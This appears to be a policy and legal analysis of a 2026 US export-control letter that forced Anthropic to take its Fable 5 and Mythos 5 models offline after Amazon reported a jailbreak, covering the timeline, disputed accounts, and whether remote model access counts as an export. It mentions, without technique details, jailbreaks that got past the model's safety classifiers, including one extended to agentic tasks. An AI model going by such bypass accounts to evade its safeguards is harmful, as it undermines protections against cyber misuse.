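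The British institute's work is a better reason for concern than Amazon's. Its researchers started with a jailbreak for single exchanges and extended it to agentic work within days, the kind of progression that officials feared. CNAS adds that newer attack methods have again made jailbreaks easier to find and that no model is immune in principle. But Anthropic had reported the institute's result when it launched Fable 5, and the US government had taken part in the testing. Amazon's finding should therefore have changed the government's estimate of the danger only slightly.

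One official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. Anthropic had disclosed that risk in its launch post, so the complaint is stronger as an objection to the launch than as a charge of concealment. The Decoder points out that Amodei warned in 2023 that a jailbreak "could be life or death". His company then released a model while expecting that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak. Reasonable people can think that too great a risk for a model with these abilities, and could have thought so on June 9, before Amazon had reported anything.

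Anthropic wrote on June 30 that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but the public had been able to use the model for only three days. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, had tested both the launch safeguards and a new version that blocks Amazon's technique over 99% of the time. It said they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The wording is Anthropic's, and it appeared on the day the government lifted the controls, when the company had every reason to stress agreement. If that summary is fair, specialists in the department that imposed the controls thought highly of the launch safeguards even though Amazon had got past them.

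## How the decision was made on June 11 and 12

Amazon's warning reached senior officials on Thursday, June 11, and by the next night both models were offline. Anthropic said publicly that the June 12 letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The other times come from news reports, which rely mostly on anonymous sources who favoured one side or the other.

| Time (Eastern) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
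| June 11 | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, tells White House officials and then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak | Herrera and Nolan, from two people familiar with Amazon |
| Evening of June 11 to morning of June 12 | At least five other companies call officials | Axios, from unnamed sources |
| "Early" on June 12 | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model | Axios, from an official |
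| 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | Axios, from an Anthropic source |
| Before the letter | Amodei argues Anthropic's case in several calls | Nolan, relaying Politico |
| 5:21 p.m. | The June 12 letter arrives | Anthropic |
| By about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline | Herrera and Nolan |

### Jassy's warning

Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak before it told the government, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), which carried a Financial Times report. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy then brought up the finding on a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos largely because AI-driven attacks could threaten the financial system.

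According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Bessent had recently helped Anthropic by working with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, to re-engage with the company. Jassy told Bessent about Fable 5 but also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other developers. It is unclear whether Jassy expected export controls to follow.

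Some reports, including those by the Financial Times and by Sy and Hudgins of PBS News, date Jassy's warning to Friday instead of Thursday. He may well have spoken to officials on both days, since the calls from companies continued into Friday morning. The first conversation was almost certainly on Thursday, because the most detailed accounts agree on that day and a first warning on Friday would have left very little time before the 1 p.m. ultimatum.

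The sources also disagree about whether Amazon volunteered its finding. Politico's source said the government had asked for feedback, whereas in Herrera and Nolan's account Jassy raised the subject himself. They could both be right, since officials may have asked Amazon for its general opinion of Fable 5 and Jassy may then have mentioned this result unprompted. Or Politico's source may have been referring to when White House officials sent Jassy to Bessent. Neither account shows that the government commissioned the test.

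Much less is known about the other companies, which Axios, GeekWire and Fox Business don't name. Axios counts at least five besides Amazon, but GeekWire, citing Axios, counts Amazon among the five. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that five other companies had also found the workaround, which is doubtful because Anthropic understood that officials had received only one jailbreak. Reuters, in Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), says only that Jassy was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns.

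### Ninety minutes or hours of requests

A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that in its first call, the government gave no details and only asked the company to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes. Officials describe a much longer effort. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* quotes a senior White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours".

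These accounts can be reconciled. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 p.m. expired at 2:30, almost three hours before the letter arrived. Even if officials first called at 1 p.m., they could have spent more than four hours pressing Anthropic before sending the letter. The deadline was almost certainly set in the earlier phone call, although some reports say Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the order itself. The models stayed up for more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

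NDTV writes that the attempt to persuade Anthropic lasted around 24 hours. This is probably a misreading of Politico, which described a "whirlwind 24 hours" leading up to the order, as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. About a day passed between Jassy's warning and the letter, and officials spent part of that time talking among themselves.

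The main conflict between the two accounts is over Friday morning. The official who spoke to Axios said the talks began "early Friday", while Anthropic's side describes the 90-minute request as the first contact. Phone records would settle this, but neither side has published any.

Officials also complained that they could not reach Amodei. One told Fox Business that the company had said he was at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Politico reported, according to Digital Today, that Amodei came to the phone after about an hour and a quarter. Both figures could be accurate if other executives responded first. If officials started looking for him at 1 p.m., he joined about 15 minutes before the deadline.

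Three calls with Amodei followed. IAPP lists Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among the officials who took part. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, but the officials were "unmoved", and Bessent told him during one call that he was making a bad decision, according to Nolan.

Officials say they turned to export controls only because the talks had failed. But an Anthropic source told Axios that Amodei and his colleagues spoke with the administration after it had told them export rules were coming. If so, officials had already decided when Amodei began to argue.

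### Whether Anthropic refused

David Sacks made the most direct accusation, writing on June 13 that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused", as the Miami Herald quotes him. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he added that Anthropic had prioritized keeping its consumer product live over safety. A source familiar with the administration's thinking similarly told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was "no, we're not going to do anything".

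People close to Anthropic say that it never refused to fix the problem, but they do not say that it agreed to withdraw the model. It evidently did not agree, because Fable 5 was still running when the letter arrived. Anthropic turned down, or at least did not act on, the request to take the models offline. The two sides still dispute whether it also refused to work on a repair.

Anthropic could not have fixed the model within 90 minutes, so the demand to fix or withdraw it by then was in practice a demand to withdraw it. Security experts told the Financial Times that fixing this kind of problem takes weeks, and 18 days passed before the government lifted the controls. None of these accounts describes Anthropic offering a date for a fix or asking for more time, either of which would have made the charge that it had refused much harder to support.

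Anthropic's complaint about missing information is strongest for the first call, because the company could not judge a "national security threat" that nobody had described. But by the time Amodei argued that Amazon's bypass was narrow, he knew what the dispute was about, and Amazon had already told Anthropic of the finding. The letter gave no specifics, according to Anthropic's statement.

A promise to repair Fable 5 might also not have been enough. On the night of the letter, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). No change to Fable 5 could have met that condition. But the next day, Sacks wrote that the administration wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. Either officials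 disagreed about the purpose of the controls, or the purpose changed overnight.

A US official later described two calls between Lutnick and Amodei to Axios. In the first, Lutnick said that the problem needed a fast solution and that a letter imposing export controls was on its way. Amodei read the letter, realised he would have to take the models offline, and called back that night. Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official is right, the government intended the total shutdown and used the licence requirement to get the withdrawal that officials had failed to get by asking, so the shutdown did not result from a badly drafted order or an overreaction by Anthropic. This is one anonymous account, published three weeks later, but the official had little reason to invent it, since it makes the government responsible for the shutdown.

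### Whether the government had approved the release

Anthropic told Axios that it had "explicit approval" from the government to deploy Fable 5. People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested the model and approved its launch days beforehand. In an earlier Axios story, a source close to the company said only that Anthropic had notified the government several times of the June 9 date and that the government "did not object".

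Anthropic had an agreement with CAISI to test models before release, and the government took part in testing Fable 5's safeguards. It is less certain that the government approved the release. No law required its approval, so no agency had a formal decision to issue. Testers may have told Anthropic that they were satisfied, and the company could reasonably have called that approval, even if nobody at the White House had agreed to anything. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published a message that would show what officials said.

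Officials accuse Anthropic of ignoring the spirit of the June 2 executive order. One claimed the company had failed to "honor" it, and several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear that this release would be the order's first test case. But the voluntary framework the order called for did not exist yet, so it is hard to say what Anthropic failed to do. The official quoted by Fox Business mentioned "expectations" set before the launch but did not say what they were.

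Approval on June 9 would weaken the official's claim that Anthropic "took the wrong fork" by releasing a model it knew someone could jailbreak, because the government's own testers also knew about that risk. The government could still have changed its mind on June 12 if it had learned something important in between.

### Who made the decision

Lutnick's department issued the letter, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) confirms that he signed it. The decision seems to have come from higher up. Quartz, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Trump personally authorised the restriction and chose Lutnick to coordinate the administration's handling of it. Sy and Hudgins report that the president agreed with the concerns and his team then acted, but they were interviewing a Journal reporter, so their account may rely on the same reporting. The US official who told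 Axios about Lutnick's calls said that Lutnick made the first one at Trump's direction.

That is good evidence that Trump was involved, and Lutnick is unlikely to have done this to a company valued at almost $1 trillion without Trump's agreement. The evidence doesn't show what Trump had been told about the jailbreak, or whether he chose export controls himself or approved a plan others had drawn up.

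### Kessler's testimony

The government gave no official explanation in the first week. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick asking what analysis officials had done before imposing the controls (Duncan, 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave some answers on July 14 before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The hearing was about his bureau's budget request (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*).

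Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, asked Kessler about Jassy. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When Jayapal pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. He also said the government "makes its own independent assessments" of the risks of frontier models.

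Kessler had some first-hand knowledge of the events, since NDTV lists him among the officials who joined parts of the discussions with Anthropic. His denial fits the reports about Jassy if he meant that the call prompted the government to look at the model and that its own evaluation then persuaded it to act. It would be misleading if he meant that Amazon's warning played no part. An administration official told Axios on June 12 that the department acted after another company claimed a jailbreak. Anthropic also said, in its statement on the lifting of the controls, carried by MLex (2026), that the government issued the directive after learning of Amazon's report.

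It is harder to establish what evaluation took place before 5:21 p.m. on June 12. A general statement that the government assesses frontier models does not show that anyone had assessed this jailbreak by then. It would be odd for CAISI to have raised the alarm, because agencies in its department had reportedly cleared Fable 5 for launch only days earlier. Officials could have learned from CAISI's earlier work what Mythos 5 can do, but that work cannot have covered a bypass that Amazon found after the launch.

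The government appears to have done a quick check. The NSA reportedly verified Amazon's findings, and a US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the problem needed attention. Neither report gives a date for the tests, and the government has not published the results.

The June 12 letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from BIS telling one company that it now needs a licence for specified exports. Kessler said the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review companies' applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their formal agreement to send an is-informed letter.

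People from several parts of government, including the Treasury secretary, the national cyber director and White House staff, had still discussed the matter. A formal review would have let specialists in other departments question Amazon's finding and would probably have left a written record of their reasons. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler called the restrictions a step towards objective standards for the whole government. Officials had no such standards to apply on June 12 and had at most about a day to test the jailbreak before Lutnick's letter went out.

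## What the letter ordered and why everyone lost access

In his June 12 letter, Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting Mythos 5 and Fable 5 or giving foreign persons access to them, and he threatened penalties if it went ahead without one. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive "did not order a general public shutdown". Americans in the US could lawfully have kept using both models, but everyone lost access because Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were American.

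The Commerce Department did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg obtained a copy and, according to Duncan, published it. Reuters saw a copy on June 15. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock also read the letter and, in *BIS's legal theory for ordering Anthropic to shut down Fable access* (2026), described it as mostly "legalese" and references to export-control laws.

### The terms of the letter

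The letter's main requirement is a single sentence addressed to Amodei. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a reprint of Bloomberg's story, quotes it. The sentence begins "Until further notice", so the requirement had no end date. In a June 18 letter from Representative Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), four House members asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to withdraw the requirement and who would decide.

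Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for "an individually-validated license", which officials grant only after reviewing a specific application. Many other exports fall under standing exceptions that let companies ship to certain countries without applying. The June 12 letter allowed no such exception for allies, so Anthropic needed a licence for a customer in Canada as well as for one in China.

The sentence covers "the Mythos or Fable models" without version numbers. Anthropic took this to mean Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and told customers that all its other models would stay available. The phrase could literally cover Mythos Preview too, unless the letter defines it more narrowly elsewhere. News reports on the letter name only the two newer models.

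Lutnick then listed five kinds of transaction, each with its own meaning in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS issues these rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind most US controls on civilian technology. The examples below assume, as the department did, that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it, which many export lawyers dispute.

| Term | Usual meaning | Example |
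|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending something from the US to another country | A German company uses Fable 5 from Berlin |
| Reexport | Sending it on from one foreign country to another | The company extends its access to a partner in Poland |
| Transfer (in-country) | Changing who uses it, or for what, within one foreign country | The company lets another German firm use its access |
| Deemed export | Releasing technology to a foreign person inside the US | An Indian engineer on a work visa uses Fable 5 in San Francisco |
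| Deemed reexport | Releasing it abroad to a citizen of a third country | An Indian engineer uses Fable 5 in the German company's office |

The requirement applied "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". It therefore covered anyone outside the US, including an American working in London, as well as foreign persons inside the US. Anthropic's public statement mentions only foreign nationals, so it leaves out Americans abroad. It also makes the rule sound slightly broader inside the US than it was, because a foreign citizen with permanent residence is not a foreign person under the EAR.

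Lutnick explained how to submit an application and warned that a breach would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Under ECRA, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose civil fines without proving intent, so Anthropic could have been fined even for an honest mistake in screening users.

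Lutnick cited two provisions as his authority, both described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA authorises the department to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when it sees too great a risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in countries such as China and Russia. It is for the courts to decide whether these provisions can support a worldwide requirement, which one of Anthropic's customers has challenged.

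Reuters reported that Lutnick acted because officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, while Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports fit the same letter. Lutnick asserted a risk of that kind, which he had to do to use section 744.22(b), but gave no facts to support it. Neither account of the letter mentions a jailbreak, Amazon or a customer with ties to China.

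The stated risk is about who might obtain the models, so it fits the SK Telecom dispute better than it fits Amazon's finding. But this is weak evidence of officials' actual concerns, because the provision required roughly that wording whatever their motive. The four House members asked for the factual basis of the risk finding. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give that finding some basis in the public record, but it knows of no precedent for using such grounds to restrict every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

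### How BIS had used is-informed letters

Exporters normally consult published rules to find out whether they need a licence. An is-informed letter imposes a licence requirement on one company as soon as it receives the notice. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters typically concern specific buyers that officials suspect of involvement in weapons of mass destruction, and often come before a broader public rule.

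Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, disclosed a well-known example in 2022. That August, the government told the company that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. BIS published general rules on advanced chips in October. A private letter suits this kind of case because a public proposal would give buyers time to stockpile. The seller can also comply fairly easily, since it knows where it is shipping each chip and can keep selling to everyone else.

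Lutnick used the same tool, an is-informed letter, to restrict Fable 5, which was much harder to divide up because people could reach it online from almost anywhere. The restriction applied to everyone outside the US and many people inside it. Just Security considers the use of such a letter ordinary but the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The Trump administration had also been relaxing controls on AI until then. Export-control specialist Chris McGuire said on the ChinaTalk podcast that the Biden administration had already regulated exports of AI models, and that the Trump administration was not enforcing those controls. According to Mayer Brown, the Biden rule covered model weights, the numbers learned in training that, with the model's architecture, make up the working model. Anthropic's customers sent requests to servers that held the weights of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but never received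 the weights themselves.

### Why a nationality rule became a total shutdown

Anthropic said everyone lost access because the order took effect immediately and the company, as it put it on June 30, had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A group of senators repeated this explanation without questioning it in their August *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

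The explanation is convincing for Fable 5. A chatbot company can usually estimate a user's location from their internet connection, but not their citizenship, so Anthropic could not tell a French student in Boston from an American one. Blocking connections from abroad would have cut off most of the people covered by the letter, but not foreign persons in the US or anyone abroad who disguised their location.

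Business customers were a harder problem because many of them use Claude through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. Anthropic can see which customer's account a request comes from but often can't see who, if anyone, is behind it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig lists the places a company would have to check, including internal tools with a built-in model, autonomous agents, and any system that automatically passes prompts or code to a restricted model. If an American company's coding tool sent a foreign employee's work to Fable 5, that could count as a deemed export even if the employee had no Claude account.

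Anthropic also sold access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, which have their own customers. To screen everyone, Anthropic would have needed reliable nationality information from companies that might never have collected it. It received the letter late on a Friday afternoon.

The explanation is weaker for Mythos 5. Only approved organisations could use that model, so Anthropic knew who its customers were and could have asked the American ones to limit access to citizens and permanent residents. Some employers, especially defence contractors, already keep records of their employees' citizenship and residency because of export controls. But the organisations would have needed time to change their systems, and Anthropic would have had to rely on their assurances while risking penalties itself. Anthropic gave the same reason for both models in its statements and didn't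 discuss a separate arrangement for Mythos 5.

Lutnick wanted a total shutdown, according to the US official who later described his calls with Amodei to Axios. A Wall Street Journal reporter's post, collected by the aggregator Backlist, also describes the exchange. In it, Amodei says, "This means we can't have the model out", and Lutnick answers, "That's the point". The post refers to June 12 as "Friday", so it probably dates from the following week, well before Axios published its account. Both reports could come from the same person, but the post's earlier date makes it less likely that an official invented the exchange afterwards to make the government look decisive.

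If Lutnick did say this, it is unclear why he chose wording that left Americans free to use the models. The most likely explanation is that export-control law gave him power over exports and foreign persons but no comparable power to order a product off the American market.

### Anthropic's foreign employees

The deemed-export clause covered Anthropic's own staff. An engineer on a work visa needed a licence to use a model they might have helped build, while a colleague with a green card did not. Companies that work with controlled technology usually apply for licences for particular employees before giving them access. Anthropic had no chance to do so, because neither model had been under such a control until the letter arrived.

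Anthropic also had to keep its foreign staff away from both models, which switching off customers' access did not do. Its statements don't describe how it did this or how many people were affected. The restriction could have slowed the repair that Sacks said the administration wanted, since anyone testing a new safeguard for Fable 5 has to be able to run the model. The published accounts don't cover whether it did.

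Two weeks later, Lutnick's June 26 letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, Tech Policy Press). The letter did not address the requirement for Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown. Both are the same underlying model, so the exemption probably made much of the technical work easier, but those employees still formally needed a licence for Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

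Customers would have faced the same problem if Anthropic had kept the models running for Americans. The law firm Steptoe noted that global firms might have to decide which lawyers and staff could use which tools by citizenship instead of role. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that such restrictions could slow software repairs, "fracture teams", and push people towards less transparent workarounds.

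### Whether a US-only service was possible later

"Real-time" screening was impossible on June 12, but the models were unavailable long enough for Anthropic to have tried a slower method. Some people thought it was already doing so. On June 8, four days before the letter, the company had updated its privacy policy to say it might ask users to verify their age or identity, for instance by uploading a driver's licence or passport.

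The timing of Anthropic's new ID checks for Claude was a coincidence. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* traces the plan back to December, when Anthropic announced measures to remove users under 18. In April the company said it was working with Persona, an identity-checking firm. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, wrote that the policy applied only to a small subset of users and was "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout".

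These checks would not have been enough anyway. Most states' driver's licences don't show citizenship, and foreigners living in the US on visas can get them. A US passport would prove citizenship, but many Americans don't have one, and permanent residents would need different documents. The policy also did not apply to Team, Enterprise or API customers, according to Techzine, and nationality was hardest to establish in that part of Anthropic's business.

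Some websites nevertheless reported that Fable 5 had come back around June 18 or 19, and some of them said it had returned with nationality-based controls. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) had published the claim as fact but withdrew it on June 22 because it could not substantiate it. Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended that day.

Anthropic could probably have built a US-only service for a limited group of business customers within weeks. American organisations could have certified that only citizens and permanent residents would use the model, and Anthropic could have blocked connections from abroad. Opening Fable 5 to individual Americans would have taken longer, required millions of people to upload sensitive documents, and still let some foreign persons through.

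Neither side had much reason to pursue a US-only version. It would have met the terms of the letter but left Amazon's jailbreak available to anyone in the US who could pass the check. If Lutnick's aim was to get the model off the market, officials might have imposed a new restriction. Anthropic had customers worldwide and was meeting officials almost daily to get the whole order lifted.

The way access returned also suggests that dividing users by nationality was never practical. On June 26 the department exempted a list of organisations and "their foreign national employees", as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. This let an Indian engineer at a listed organisation use Mythos 5 while an American working abroad for an unlisted one still had no access.

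### Customers and security teams

Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout, which limited the immediate damage. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days, so few companies can have come to depend on it. Anthropic wrote that the government had recalled a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure probably covers everyone who could have used Fable 5.

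Some systems probably broke. Greenberg Traurig warned of interruptions for companies whose software used Fable 5, particularly if the software switched to the latest model automatically. The firm advised them to find every tool that might call either model, including through aliases and cloud platforms, and reroute or disable it. Even switching to Opus 4.8 could require a new review if a company had promised its customers a particular model or way of handling data. According to The State of AI, a newsletter, the models disappeared overnight from corporate systems in finance, healthcare and infrastructure.

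Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government on June 23, The Next Web (2026) reported. The US legal-technology company has employees in Canada.

Security teams that had been using Mythos 5 lost more than those using Fable 5. Fable 5's classifiers already sent most sensitive security questions to Opus 4.8, so defenders who used Fable 5 for such questions often got the same answers before and after the shutdown. Organisations in Project Glasswing had been using Mythos 5 without those restrictions. Gloster told Bloomberg Government that companies with Mythos access had been using it to find flaws and test defences, and that the order left them less time to prepare before attackers made full use of similar models.

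How much these partners lost depends partly on whether they could go back to Mythos Preview, which was only modestly weaker. Anthropic's statement that all its other models would be unaffected implies that they could. But Gloster and others at the time spoke of Mythos as gone, without distinguishing Mythos 5 from Mythos Preview. If the partners did keep Mythos Preview, most of them lost little in practice, and the organisations still waiting for their first access suffered most.

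### The security experts' letter

Alex Stamos and his fellow signatories sent his open letter, *On Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, to Lutnick and Cairncross on Sunday, June 14, asking them to lift the controls. PixelMind AI, drawing on TechCrunch, counted 76 signatories, including Katie Moussouris, the internet engineer Paul Vixie and Casey Ellis, founder of the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd. Reuters soon counted more than 80, and Bloomberg Government more than 100 by June 16. The signatories worked for companies including Nvidia, Adobe, Zoom, Google and Sophos, according to Fortune.

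The signatories argued that Amazon's technique had only unlocked secure code review, the routine checking of software for weaknesses, and that this should not count as an offensive capability. According to SC Media, they wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They added that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders" while adversaries were advancing quickly.

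Those two claims are in tension. If GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's older models could do nearly the same work, defenders would lose little by switching to them. But the government had more reason to worry about who else might use Mythos 5 if it was so much better that losing it put defenders in danger. The signatories can hold both views if they think the models had a real but modest advantage, which is all that most of their argument requires. Their stronger objection was that the government had not shown a risk large enough to justify the disruption, since officials had published no evidence.

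The letter matters because many of its signatories were responsible for protecting large companies, and they judged that losing these tools was worse for security than leaving Fable 5 on sale.

### Allied governments

Foreign governments and companies lost access on the same terms, whether allies or adversaries. As written, the restriction even covered the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had "stunted" the cyber capabilities of US allies, but gave no example of an attack or delayed repair that resulted from it.

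Politicians reacted mainly to how easily Washington had cut them off. Nolan collected responses from both sides of the Channel. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and the internet and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election, called the episode a "wake-up call". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited it before the G7 summit as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology, according to The State of AI.

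In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 before it went offline. They had had access for only three days, so they were probably still trying it out. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, argued that sovereignty was now more about "code than cannons" and blamed British policy for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI.

These politicians were calling for what many of them call "sovereign AI", meaning that a country controls the models, computing infrastructure and data it depends on. Many Europeans had wanted this for years, and some of the speakers were making arguments they would have made anyway. But the June 12 letter gave them a much better example than they had before. The US had withdrawn a commercial product from its closest allies within hours, without telling them why or exempting their governments.

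Building a national competitor to Anthropic would take years and a great deal of money. Open-weight models are a quicker alternative because companies can download them and run them on their own servers. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that once a country restricts others' access to a technology, they will rationally look for alternatives. In early July, Fortune (2026) reported that even in the US many more businesses were discussing open models, and that the most capable of these models all came from Chinese companies. Businesses that chose Chinese models to avoid another sudden cut-off would risk Washington restricting those next.

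## Whether using a model over the internet is an export

Export controls traditionally apply when something leaves the country or when a foreign person learns how controlled technology works. Lutnick's June 12 letter applied them to people typing requests to a model that stayed on its provider's servers. The central legal question about the order is whether the law allows this.

Assuming the servers were in the US, the letter required a licence for a Canadian engineer in Toronto to use Fable 5 over the internet, and for a French researcher on a work visa to handle the model's weights at Anthropic's San Francisco office. A US citizen in Ohio and a lawful permanent resident in Texas needed no licence to use the model over the internet, because they were in the US and neither was a foreign person, but they lost access in the shutdown anyway.

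### What the government could control

BIS regulates "items", meaning commodities, software and technology. Nearly every item in the US is "subject to the EAR", but BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explains that this alone does not make a licence necessary. Another rule, or a letter like Lutnick's, has to require one for particular exports. The government therefore had to identify both an item and an export of that item. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that the rules address releasing a file but fit awkwardly when a model answers prompts in real time.

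Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control: the weights, the dangerous content a model can produce, and any access to the running model. The weights fit the idea of an export most easily because they are a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. The Biden-era rule, which the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would rescind, covered them. But a control on weights would affect only the researcher, because the other three never receive them.

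Lutnick's letter instead named "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", as quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. That wording indicates that the letter did not cover Mythos Preview. According to Mayer Brown, if the model itself is the controlled item, this is the first time the department has treated a model that way. The EAR's definition of technology contains the word "models", but the firm says the word has been there since at least 1996, long before anyone sold access to a system like Fable 5. ECRA defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter names no such item.

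The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic had a "plausible out", because the EAR exclude software that is widely available to the public. This argument looks weak for Fable 5, because the exclusion covers software that the public can get without restrictions on sharing it, and Anthropic's customers never had a copy of the model.

### Exports, deemed exports and releases

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* first defines an export as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". It also covers deemed exports, which are releases of technology or source code to foreign persons inside the US. Source code is the form of a program that people write and read. The definition of deemed exports expressly excludes object code, the form that a computer runs. The law treats a deemed export as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent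 residency, which for the researcher is France.

Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange either in speech or writing. The researcher opens and works with the weights, which the Harvard essay calls "probably a technology release". This is a deemed export under both the letter and the older reading of the rules, and the letter imposed a licence requirement on it.

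Weights resemble object code in some ways, because they are a huge set of numbers that a computer uses and no person can read. If a court treated them as object code, even the researcher's work would not be a deemed export. Neither Rozenshtein nor the Harvard essay takes that view. A foreign colleague who only chats with Fable 5 is in a different position from the researcher, because the colleague sees only what a customer would see.

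The Toronto engineer is outside the US, so the question is whether Anthropic transmits an item to Canada. The engineer sends prompts to the server and receives answers, but the weights and source code stay where they are.

### How BIS had treated remote use

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) last rewrote these definitions in 2016. Its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* explains that an inspection counts as a release only if it actually reveals technology or source code. A foreign person's "theoretical or potential access" is not enough. For example, an employee who could open a folder of controlled designs but never does has not received a release. The Toronto engineer has even less access, because normal use of Fable 5 does not let users open the weights.

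BIS also wrote in 2016 that the EAR "do not control services as such", with two exceptions. One covers Americans who help with missiles or with chemical or biological weapons in various countries, and the other covers servicing an item involved in a violation. Anthropic sells access to Fable 5 as a service, and ordinary use falls under neither exception.

Three advisory opinions, which are BIS's written answers to companies' questions, support the same conclusion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told one company that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sent the user no commodity, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality, which Anthropic could not establish in June 2026. A second opinion, in January 2011, dealt with foreign staff who maintain a cloud provider's servers.

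The third is the closest to Anthropic's case. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS considered customers who used a program on a US server without downloading it, and concluded that "there is no export of software". DeButts (2014) wrote that this opinion completed the guidance on how companies could legally offer such services across borders without an export licence.

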